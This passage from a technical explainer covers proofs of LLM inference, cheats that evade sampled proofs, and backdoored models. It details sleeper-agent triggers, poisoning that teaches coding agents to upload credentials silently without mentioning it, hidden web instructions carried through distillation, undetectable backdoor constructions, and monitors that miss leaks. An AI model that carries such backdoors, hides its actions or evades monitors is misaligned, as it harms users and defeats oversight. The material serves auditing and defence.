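A client that relies on VeriAttn's checks still has to trust an enclave to keep its random vectors secret. A zero-knowledge proof of inference requires neither an enclave nor trust in the provider's hardware. The provider sends a proof with its answer, and the client uses an ordinary computer to check that the answer came from the weights the provider committed to, without seeing those weights.

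Wang (2026) stresses in *NanoZK* that the proof does not hide the prompt from the provider, who still reads it in plain text, as in any ordinary service. "Zero knowledge" here means that the people who check the proof learn nothing about the weights.

### Commit, prove, verify

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the arrangement that most of these systems share.

1. The provider publishes the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) and a weight commitment.
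2. The client sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns an answer.
3. The provider generates a proof, either straight away or later, if someone asks to audit that answer.
4. The client's software checks the proof:

$$\mathrm{Verify}(A,\ x,\ y,\ \mathrm{Com}(W),\ \pi) \in \{\text{accept},\ \text{reject}\}$$

Here *A* is the architecture, *x* the prompt, *y* the answer, Com(*W*) the weight commitment and *π* the proof. The provider has almost no chance of passing the check unless it has weights that match the commitment and produce *y* from *x*. If a router has changed the answer, the client's *y* differs from the one in the proof and the check fails.

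The commitment must let the provider prove facts about the weights without publishing them. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, arranges the weights in rows and uses an error-correcting code to stretch each row to four times its length. Two rows that differ in a single weight then differ in about three quarters of their stretched positions, so checking some random positions exposes a false row. A hash tree, like the one in a transparency log, reduces all the rows to one short value.

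Each check normally reveals a few of the stretched positions, and after enough checks an observer could reconstruct the weights. This is presumably why a provider using FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, must repeat its commitment after about 16 million requests. Song avoids the limit by checking the positions inside the proof, where nobody sees them.

### How a proof covers billions of multiplications

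The provider has to express the model's computation as equations. Every number in the computation, including the weights and intermediate results, becomes a variable, and each step becomes an equation that links some of them. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock, so it never needs rounding. Wang estimates that one pass through GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, would take more than a billion equations.

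For matrix products, Song's system and *Sable* (2026), another proof system, use a method called sumcheck. They first combine the entries of the matrix using random numbers, as in Freivalds' check, so the client has only one long sum to check. Sumcheck then shortens that sum.

Take the sum 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. The provider draws a line through each pair of numbers. The line *a*(*k*) = 1 + *k* gives 1 and 2 when *k* is 0 and 1, and *b*(*k*) = 5 + 2*k* gives 5 and 7. The provider sends the product of the two lines:

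$$g(k) = (1+k)(5+2k) = 5 + 7k + 2k^2$$

The client checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 5 + 14 = 19. Then it picks a random *k*, say 3, and calculates *g*(3) = 44. It now needs only *a*(3) = 4 and *b*(3) = 11, whose product is 44.

A provider that claimed the sum was 20 would have to send a different formula for *g*. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of *k*, and Song's system picks *k* from about 2¹⁹² values, so the client would almost certainly notice. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The last round leaves one value that depends on the weights, and the provider proves that this value is consistent with the weight commitment.

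In practice, the client doesn't take part in these rounds. The provider computes each random number by hashing everything it has committed to up to that point, so it can't see the number before it commits. It also mixes random masks into its messages so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

Some steps of a model, such as the exponentials in attention, are not additions or multiplications. NanoZK, Wang's system, replaces each of these functions with a table of 65,536 precomputed values and proves that every value the model used is in the table. For a division *a*/*b*, the provider supplies the result *c* and proves that *a* = *b* × *c*.

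A single equation can cover a large number of lookups. Song's system uses one of this form:

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\lambda - q_j} = \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\lambda - t_i}$$

Here *q* stands for the values the model looked up, *t* for the entries in the table, *m* for how often the model used each entry, and *λ* for a random number. Suppose the table contains 1, 2 and 4, and the model looked up 2, 2 and 4. Both sides then equal 2/(*λ* − 2) + 1/(*λ* − 4). If the provider had used a 3, the left side would contain 1/(*λ* − 3), which has no matching term on the right.

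The tables introduce small errors, but Wang found that they barely affected how well models with up to 1.1 billion weights predicted text.

### Why most systems prove an integer copy

GPUs run models for users in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. Proving that exact computation would require extra equations for every rounding, so most systems instead prove the computation for a copy of the model that uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

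The integer copy of a model rounds differently from the original, so their answers can diverge, as honest providers' answers do. According to Ticong, FlashProve's researchers found that none of 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choices at every token. SLP, another 2026 system that Song describes, uses an integer copy that agrees with the floating-point model's first choice about 85% of the time.

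Because of these mismatches, an honest provider can't prove its ordinary answers under a strict rule. It can either serve the integer copy to its customers or use a looser rule that also accepts tokens other than the first choice, which gives the client less assurance.

Failed proofs can also leak information, because whether rounding makes a proof fail depends on hidden values inside the model. Song calculates that if rounding made the proof fail for one answer in a million, an attacker could learn something about those values by sending about a million requests.

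### What proofs have cost

Early systems were slow even on small models. The figures below come from the systems' developers or from later papers that cite them. Qu, Sun and colleagues presented their system in *zkGPT* in 2025, and Polyhedra (2025), a company that builds proof software, announced zkPyTorch the same year. noze warns in *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* that the preprint behind zkPyTorch's figure doesn't describe the test setup.

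| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 version with 81 million weights | 128 virtual CPU cores | 3,652 s |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | One A100 GPU | 803 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3-8B | One CPU core | About 150 s per token |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million weights | GPU, projected | About 14 min |
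| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 GPU | About 9 s for 1,024 tokens |

The proving times are hard to compare because the systems ran on different hardware and proved texts of different lengths. *Sable* divides each time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. By this measure, zkLLM took 30.2 picoseconds, FlashProve took 0.56 (counting only the weights it used for each token), and Sable took between 0.48 and 0.75 on a model with 32 billion weights. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the one zkLLM used. Unlike zkLLM and FlashProve, Sable also doesn't hide the weights.

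Checking proofs became fast before generating them did. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that a 183 KB proof took 388 seconds to generate and 2.36 seconds to check.

NanoZK, first published in March 2026, proves each layer separately, so several machines can work on different layers at once. Each layer's proof contains a fingerprint of the values that enter the layer and another of the values that leave it. The client checks that the fingerprint leaving one layer matches the one entering the next. The complete proof for a 12-layer GPT-2 is only about 83 KB. However, the largest complete layer that Wang measured was 128 numbers wide, compared with 768 in GPT-2, and took 94 seconds on a CPU. The 14 minutes in the table is an estimate for a GPU.

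### FlashProve

Anthropic researchers built FlashProve with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They described it in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and published the code.

Anthropic tested FlashProve, its prototype for provable inference, on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. This type of model divides part of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights at a time, which greatly reduces the amount of computation to prove. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. The provider needs 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and the client downloads the 6.5 MB commitment only once.

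VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Infobae also mentions Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code.

Each FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and a computer with 24 processor threads checks it in about 17 seconds. A coding agent that made 200 requests a day would download almost 4 GB of proofs and spend nearly an hour checking them. Checking a few answers afterwards would probably be more practical than making the agent wait before every tool call.

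The provider needs much more compute. Song reports a proving time per GPU 71 to 93 times as long as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, takes to read the same text. Writing an answer takes longer than reading it, so the multiple would be smaller for a long answer. A provider that proved every answer would still need many times the GPUs it uses to serve them.

Infobae, citing Anthropic's technical report, also describes other limits of FlashProve. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, while a coding agent's prompts often run to many thousands. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, and its proofs cover an integer copy of the model that chooses tokens without randomness. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

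The researchers proved the protocol secure in Lean, a proof-checking language, and wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, but the C++ version has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security adds that people still have to check by hand that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system. The program that makes the proofs isn't formally verified either. A mistake there shouldn't let a false proof pass, since the verifier still checks each proof, but it could cause a proof to reveal more than it should.

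### Proving only a sample

A provider can save a lot of work by proving only a few randomly chosen parts of the computation, as SLP does. For Llama-2-70B, SLP proved 5 of 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds. It does not hide the model's weights.

If the provider draws the sample itself by hashing its own commitment, it can keep changing a random number in the commitment and hashing again until the sample includes no block it cheated on. Song reports that each attempt takes 12.5 milliseconds in SLP, which samples only three blocks from the middle of the model. A provider that cheated on half of the middle blocks would succeed after about eight attempts on average, or a tenth of a second. SLP therefore needs an outside party to supply the random numbers that select the sample.

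Song's FlashProve-Next aims to make sampling safe against repeated attempts and to prove the floating-point computation that users actually get. It works in five steps.

1. The provider commits to its weights in the number format it really uses, its other settings, and the largest rounding error it allows for each type of operation.
2. The model runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and a small added program records the inputs and outputs of each matrix product and attention step.
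3. When the answer is finished, a background program commits to the whole record.
4. A hash of the commitment, the request and the answer chooses the parts to prove. Parts that take more computing are more likely to be chosen.
5. For each chosen part, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within the allowed rounding error.

Each recalculation starts from recorded values, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next. In tests on five models, the checks rejected none of about 1.85 million honest matrix and expert calculations. If a GPU rounds more than the provider's commitment allows, honest proofs fail, but cheating doesn't become easier.

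The proof also checks a sample of the tokens. The provider has committed to a secret key that determines the randomness used in sampling, so the promised model's scores largely determine each next token. If a cheaper model wrote the answer and the promised model only read it, activation fingerprints would not reveal the substitution, but many of the tokens would differ from those selected by the key and the promised model's scores.

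### How many samples are enough

If a fraction *s* of the work is bad and the proof checks *k* random parts, the chance of catching the provider in one attempt is:

$$1 - (1-s)^k$$

With half the work bad and 105 samples, the provider passes only if all 105 samples land in the good half, which has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song assumes that a provider might make 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service. At a billion attempts per second, that would take nearly 600 years. Its chance of ever passing is then at most:

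$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}$$

Song allows a total risk of 2⁻⁴⁰ and reserves half of it for weaknesses in other parts of the proof, which leaves about one in two trillion for sampling. With 104 samples, the risk from sampling alone would use up the whole 2⁻⁴⁰.

Song takes three samples of this size, one each from reading the prompt, writing the answer and choosing the tokens. A single sample could miss cheating that affects only the writing. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 500, writing is about 5% of the computation, so a provider could use a cheap model for all of it and still leave 95% of the work correct.

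If an outside party supplies the random numbers, the provider has fewer chances to retry. For this case, Song assumes 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a risk of 2⁻²⁰, which requires 51 samples in each pool.

### What the sampling concedes

Song's guarantee covers only a provider that gets at least half of the work in a pool wrong. At this default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the tokens, without violating the statement that the proof establishes. A stricter threshold requires more samples:

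| Share of bad work that the guarantee covers | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost, compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% or more | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% or more | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

By this formula, the default should also catch some smaller cheats, because every sampled part has to pass. A provider that skipped 30% of the work in one pool would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ attempts on average to get a sample that included none of the skipped work. Skipping 10% would take only about 64,000 attempts, which is probably within reach, because each new attempt requires little more than changing a random number and hashing again.

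Counting the bad work correctly was also difficult. In an early version, a provider could skip half of a model's layers and record zeros as their inputs. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so almost every recorded calculation was correct. This saved 38% of the computing, but the checks counted only about 0.01% of the work as bad. Song now also counts a part as bad if any of the steps just before it were bad, which raises the figure to 38%, still below the default threshold.

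A provider can skip more computation undetected when prompts are long, because attention gives most earlier tokens a tiny weight. Ignoring those tokens can change the result by less than ordinary rounding does, so a test that accepts honest rounding has to accept this too. Song found that, in the best case for the cheater, this could save 12–15% of the computation with 4,000 tokens and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more value for each attention step reduced the savings to 6–8% at 4,000 tokens and 19–37% at the longer lengths.

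Song also describes a cheat that sets the model's internal values for the prompt to zero after the first few layers. In an 80-layer model, stopping after layer 6 would remove about 92% of the work on the prompt, but only about 4% of the work would count as bad in the checks. Nobody has measured how much this would damage the answers. Song excludes this cheat from the guarantee because it is useful only for fooling this proof system. That is a weak reason, since a provider that wants to cheat customers who check proofs has an incentive to use it.

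The recording also slows the service. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the slowdown was 1.2% to 13.1%, and only one of the six settings met Song's target of 3%. The service is nearly unmodified, but the model software has to adopt Song's rule for choosing tokens, which slowed the writing of answers by a further 3.8% to 7.2% on a smaller model.

The largest model Song has proved with a full set of samples has only 0.6 billion weights. The proof used 153 samples and took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore suggests proving a random 1% of answers, so that proving would take about as much compute in total as serving. On Qwen3-4B, Song used only six samples, four for the computation and two for the choice of tokens. If a provider cheated on half the work, four samples would miss it one time in 16.

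Song proved some of the matrix products for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the proof revealed the weights involved and did not link them to the answer the user received. Storage could be a problem for still larger models, because the commitment needs up to 64 bytes for each weight, or up to about 26 terabytes for a model the size of Maverick.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that needs less computation but offers weaker guarantees. The provider commits to all the values inside the model, which took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, and then reveals the values and weights along one path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The method doesn't hide the weights on that path, and its security depends on an assumption about how different models behave, not on standard cryptography.

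### A valid proof for a hollow model

All of these systems try to show that the provider used the weights it committed to, but a provider could choose those weights dishonestly. In Gong and colleagues' Hollow-LLM attack, a provider announces a large model but fills it with a small one, plus "ghost weights" that make the rest of the computation trivial. The proofs are still valid because the announced architecture, with the committed weights, does produce the answers.

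One way is to add layers that do nothing. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, adds its own result to the values it receives:

$$X' = X + f(X)$$

In the simplest case, the provider sets the last weights in the layer to zero. Then *f*(*X*) is always zero, and the layer passes its input on unchanged. A provider could announce an 80-layer model, do this to 60 of the layers and run only the other 20.

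The provider can also make the layers look wider. For example, it can place four copies of a small matrix along the diagonal of a large one and fill the rest with zeros. The large matrix has 16 times as many weights, but all four copies produce the same numbers, so the provider calculates them once, with a sixteenth of the multiplications that the large matrix would seem to need. Neither method requires further training, and the hollow model answers exactly as well as the small one inside it.

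How much computation the provider saves depends on how often it has to prove its answers. If it proved every answer at FlashProve's ratio, the proofs would take so much computation that the saving on inference would hardly matter, unless the ghost weights also made the proofs faster to compute. If it proved only the few answers that someone audited, it would keep most of the saving. In either case, it could charge large-model prices for a small model.

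Gong and colleagues emphasise that the attack doesn't break the cryptography. A proof doesn't show how much work the provider did or how capable the model is. They found explanations by Ledger, which makes hardware for storing cryptocurrency, and the market data company CoinGecko that wrongly describe these proofs as confirming a model's size.

### What a commitment fixes, and how to repair the gap

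A weight commitment stops the provider from changing the weights between answers. It doesn't show who trained the weights, how well they work or whether most of them do anything. A client has the same problem with the attested hash of a closed model, but a published architecture makes it easier to overlook because a valid proof seems to confirm the advertised number of weights.

The strongest fix is to compare the commitment with one from a source other than the provider. Gong and colleagues exclude from their attack any model with public weights or a trusted reference. If Meta published a commitment to Maverick, a company selling access to Maverick would have to prove its answers against that commitment, and a hollow model wouldn't match. The client should get the commitment directly from the developer, because a router could supply a commitment to a cheaper model along with valid proofs.

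This doesn't help when the developer is also the provider and keeps its weights secret. Song's system hides the architecture and doesn't prove the model's size. It relies on the developer's official commitment and on published tests of how well the checks detect common ways of cheating on that model. As with an attested hash, the client learns only that it is getting the same model as everyone else.

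The client would learn more from tests tied to the commitment. Anthropic suggests that independent evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. A hollow model would score like the small model inside it, so customers could judge it by its performance whatever size the provider claims. Gong and colleagues also mention comparing the model with reference models and monitoring the provider's systems as ways to detect exaggerated claims, though they did not test any of these.

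Gong and colleagues also call for protections that tie a proof to the amount of computing done. One option is to prove that the weights contain no large blocks of zeros, but a provider could probably disguise the blocks by mixing the rows of one matrix and reversing the mixing in the next. A test score is harder to fake if the provider hasn't seen the questions. But it reflects only the behavior that the questions elicit, and a model with a planted backdoor can score as well as a clean one.

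## Harmful models that run exactly as promised

A developer could train a coding model to add a security hole whenever the prompt names a particular customer, then publish a commitment to the weights and run them in a genuine enclave. The measurement, the signatures and the zero-knowledge proofs would all pass, because the developer did run the model it promised. Song allows for a provider that commits to a malicious configuration. A valid proof then shows only that the provider followed that configuration.

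Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger.

### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

In 2024, Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), one trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors. Anthropic's researchers controlled the training themselves, while later studies measured what an attacker could do with a small number of poisoned examples.

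Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then random gibberish. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, learned to write gibberish after the trigger. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data for the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Poisoning becomes easier as training sets grow, because attackers need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage.

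Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) taught agents to send private user data to an outside server, testing three ways an attacker could plant this behaviour.

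The attacker might supply part of the fine-tuning data. In one test, the agent handled customer service for a simulated shop, and the trigger looked like a privacy notice in a customer's record.

The attacker might instead publish a backdoored model for other developers to adapt. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, but the agents still leaked data in more than 90% of customer service tasks for a simulated airline and in all of the web-browsing tasks.

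An attacker can also succeed without touching the data or the model. Developers often let a strong agent browse websites or use tools, then train a cheaper agent on recordings of its sessions. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and in a tool's output. The strong agent followed them, and the cheaper agent learned to do the same from the recordings. After this training, the cheaper agent obeyed the hidden instructions in 100% of shop tasks and 92% of web tasks, up from 17% and 41%.

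The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones, so their performance did not reveal the poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues then gave a poisoned shop agent further training that rewarded it for finishing tasks. Its success rate rose by about 10 percentage points, and it still leaked data more than 99% of the time.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who trains and publishes the model. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which a coding agent runs shell commands, and made a poisoned copy of each. Each copy gave the year as 2026 and added one command that uploaded the user's credentials. Everything else was the same, including the agent's reply, so the reply never mentioned the upload.

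The resulting models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, ran the extra command in at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and never mentioned it when set to always choose the most likely token. When shown the same command in its history, the original model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. On standard benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about the same as models fine-tuned only on the clean conversations.

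| Study | Training | Too few poisoned examples | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | From scratch, up to 13 billion weights | 100 | 250 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop agent | Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples | 40 (80 gave 1% success) | 100 (97% success) |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web agent | Fine-tuning on 45,000 examples | Under 225 | 454 (99% success) |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights | Under 750 | About 1,000 in many runs |

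The behaviours and the definitions of success differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Both Souly and colleagues and Pallakonda and colleagues found that whether a backdoor takes hold depends on the number of poisoned examples, and that their share of the data matters little. But Pallakonda and colleagues also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most models ran the malicious command even without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to notice. A developer that controls its own training data can easily include enough poisoned examples while keeping them outnumbered by clean ones.

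### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a contractor to train a classifier for loan applications. The contractor wants a backdoor that lets them reverse any decision by slightly changing the application, such as by altering the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the contractor's classifier from an honestly trained one. The bank may only be able to query the classifier, or it may have all the weights and the training data.

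The first construction adds a check for digital signatures to an honest classifier *h*. It treats one part of each input as a message *m* and another part as a possible signature *z*:

$$\tilde h(m,z)=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature on } m\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The contractor can get the answer it wants, *b*, on any application by signing the application with a secret key and hiding the signature in digits that nobody looks at. To find an input on which the two classifiers disagree, the bank would have to forge a signature. Testing therefore won't reveal such an input if secure signatures are possible, which requires only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

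This backdoor works with any classifier, but it is visible in the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the signature check as easy to discover by inspection. An auditor who found it would know that the model had a backdoor but still couldn't trigger it.

The second construction withstands inspection of the weights. It uses a small network that adds up many cosines and decides by the sign of the total:

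$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest contractor picks the numbers in each *g*ᵢ at random and trains only the *w*ᵢ. A dishonest one picks each *g*ᵢ so that its product with a secret key *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, which reverses the decision.

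Goldwasser and colleagues prove that telling these rigged numbers from random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. They give a similar construction for another simple network, based on a different hard problem, sparse PCA.

The contractor can run the agreed training program on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering with the random numbers. Attested training, or a proof that training followed the rules, would therefore not detect the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. The client could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest.

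The cosine backdoor also has weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better than those made with the key. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

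### How far the theory reaches language models

Both of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions that survive weight inspection apply to networks with a single hidden layer. Later work covers more realistic models.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) plants backdoors in ordinary image classifiers, including vision transformers, by adding a faint pattern to the last layers and hiding it under random noise. Finding the pattern is a sparse PCA problem, which means detecting that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in an unknown direction. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored classifier with a noisy copy of the clean one, so an auditor with the original weights would at least see that someone had changed them.

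Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor for deep networks that stays hidden, up to a small statistical error, even from a tester with unlimited computing power. It requires a first layer of fixed random numbers and other layers that roughly preserve distances. Ordinary language models don't meet the first requirement because developers train their first layer too.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to language models, but only if the honest developer also ends training with an obfuscation step, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing useful. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this step far from practical.

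None of these results shows that someone can hide a backdoor from weight inspection in a language model trained the usual way. A customer who can only send prompts to a closed model is in a weaker position, because a determined developer could probably build a backdoor that no feasible number of test prompts would find. Transformers can carry out cryptographic checks, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* mentions earlier work that built such checks into transformer weights.

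### What detectors find in practice

Backdoors that come from poisoned data are cruder than these constructions. Microsoft's scanner relies on three signs of them. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied. Backdoored models also tend to repeat their poisoned training examples when prompted with the markers that normally open a conversation. A fragment of the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. The scanner gets the model to repeat memorised text, cuts it into candidate triggers, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these signs.

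*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code. Microsoft tested it only on models with up to 14 billion weights.

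Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised examples in a backdoored model of their own. Their method starts with a public model that the auditor assumes is clean. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and misses the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures the gap across all layers *l*:

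$$s(x)=\sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

In one test model, the trigger was obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The average gap on trigger prompts was 40 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3 for prompts that came close to the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would read the prompts with the largest gaps and look for a common theme. Haselhorst and colleagues made this somewhat easier by including a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

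Pallakonda and colleagues found that a high temperature can make a backdoor activate without its trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, their poisoned models ran the malicious command in 2% to 4% of untriggered requests, while a clean model never did so in 12,000 trials. They knew which command to look for, which a real auditor would not. They also found that the poisoned weights had moved further from the original model than clean fine-tuning would explain. That comparison requires training a clean model with the same recipe, and a dishonest developer can lie about the recipe.

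Activations can also reveal a trigger as it takes effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion weights, but the researchers had planted the triggers and knew what they were.

These methods generally require the weights, so customers of closed models can't use most of them. Customers can still check tool calls before running them. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens every command and a language model reviews the most suspicious ones. It caught every malicious command and blocked 1.73% of harmless ones, which would be three or four a day for an agent that makes 200 calls daily. But all the malicious commands were the same upload, which an ordinary policy gate might well have stopped too.

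Boisvert and colleagues had much worse results with ready-made monitors. Two monitors left the shop agent's leak rate at 100%, probably because the leak used a tool the agent was allowed to use. Another, which looks for unusual activations, caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless airline tasks and every harmless web task. To judge a call to a permitted tool, a monitor has to know what the user asked for, and even then it may miss a subtle bug in otherwise good code.

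The owner of the weights could also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised training method that made removal more effective in the models tested. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a developer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers and isn't changed by ordinary further training. They suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the results, which cancels backdoors that depend on tiny changes to the input. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's changes, but too much of it makes the answers worse.

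### Other problems that pass the checks

An honest developer's model also makes mistakes. If it misreads a patient's record and recommends the wrong dose, the proof correctly shows that the committed weights produced that recommendation.

An agent's answer also depends on what its tools return. Song's proof covers which tool results the model received, but not whether they were true. If a search tool returns an invented document, the model may reason well and still reach a false conclusion.

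A provider can also refuse to answer, or turn away one customer, without having to prove anything. Song's design includes public refusal rules and a public log of outages, so that a missing proof reveals nothing about the model. A customer could use the rules and the log to check whether a refusal followed the rules, but not to force the provider to answer.

The program that runs the model can be harmful too. Microsoft distinguishes poisoned weights from malware inside a model file. Such malware can run as soon as someone loads the file. If it was already in the file when the developer hashed it, the hash will match. An enclave makes the malware harder to find, since the cloud company can't inspect the enclave's memory. Malware scanners and code reviews can catch malicious code before it goes into an enclave, but they don't detect harmful behaviour in the weights.

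### What a fixed model is worth to an auditor

Without a commitment, a provider could give auditors a clean model and customers a backdoored one. If everyone sees the same commitment, for example in a transparency log, an auditor who finds a backdoor can warn every customer whose answers carry that commitment.

Auditors can also combine their tests. If a fraction *p* of test prompts would set off the backdoor, the chance that at least one of *n* prompts does so is:

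$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, an auditor who tries 300,000 prompts has a 26% chance of finding it, and ten such auditors together have a 95% chance. If the trigger is a digital signature or a long random phrase, the chance stays close to zero no matter how many auditors take part.

An attacker who uses such a trigger risks exposing it. If the victim kept the request, the answer and the proof, the developer can't blame a router or a faulty machine, and an auditor with the weights can run the request again to confirm the behaviour. With Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor, rerunning the request would reproduce that one attack without revealing the key, but everyone who uses the model could still be warned.

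A clean audit is limited evidence that a model is safe, because the same weights can treat two customers differently. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that a backdoor's trigger can be anything the model can read in its context, such as a region, an account or a topic. If a backdoor targets one company, an auditor who never imitates that company's requests will see only normal answers. Auditors therefore need to vary names, dates and available tools as well as questions.

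An audit also covers only the version with that commitment. Many people run quantized copies made by someone other than the developer, and Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever makes the copy can add a backdoor. The audit applies to a copy only if there is evidence, such as PAL\*M provides, that the copy was made from the audited weights without further training.

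## Combining local, hardware and cryptographic protection

A router can rewrite answers from a model running audited weights, or pass on unaltered answers from the wrong model. A client therefore needs more than one protection, and it matters whether the second still works if the first fails.

The simplest change for someone who already uses a router may be to switch to one whose operator can't read the traffic. Xie and colleagues described such a router, AEGIS, in June 2026.

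### How AEGIS handles a request

AEGIS splits an ordinary router into two parts. A small relay runs in an enclave and is the only part that handles unencrypted text. The host, which is the operator's ordinary server, still handles customer logins, the choice of provider account, billing and management. Xie and colleagues built the prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's service for isolating a virtual machine from the server that started it. The user runs a small helper program and connects the coding agent to it.

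1. At the start of a session, the helper sends a nonce and the enclave returns a signed report. The helper checks the signature, debug setting, measurement, nonce and connection certificate, and sends nothing if any of them is wrong.
2. The helper sends the prompt and the customer's router key over the connection, which ends inside the enclave.
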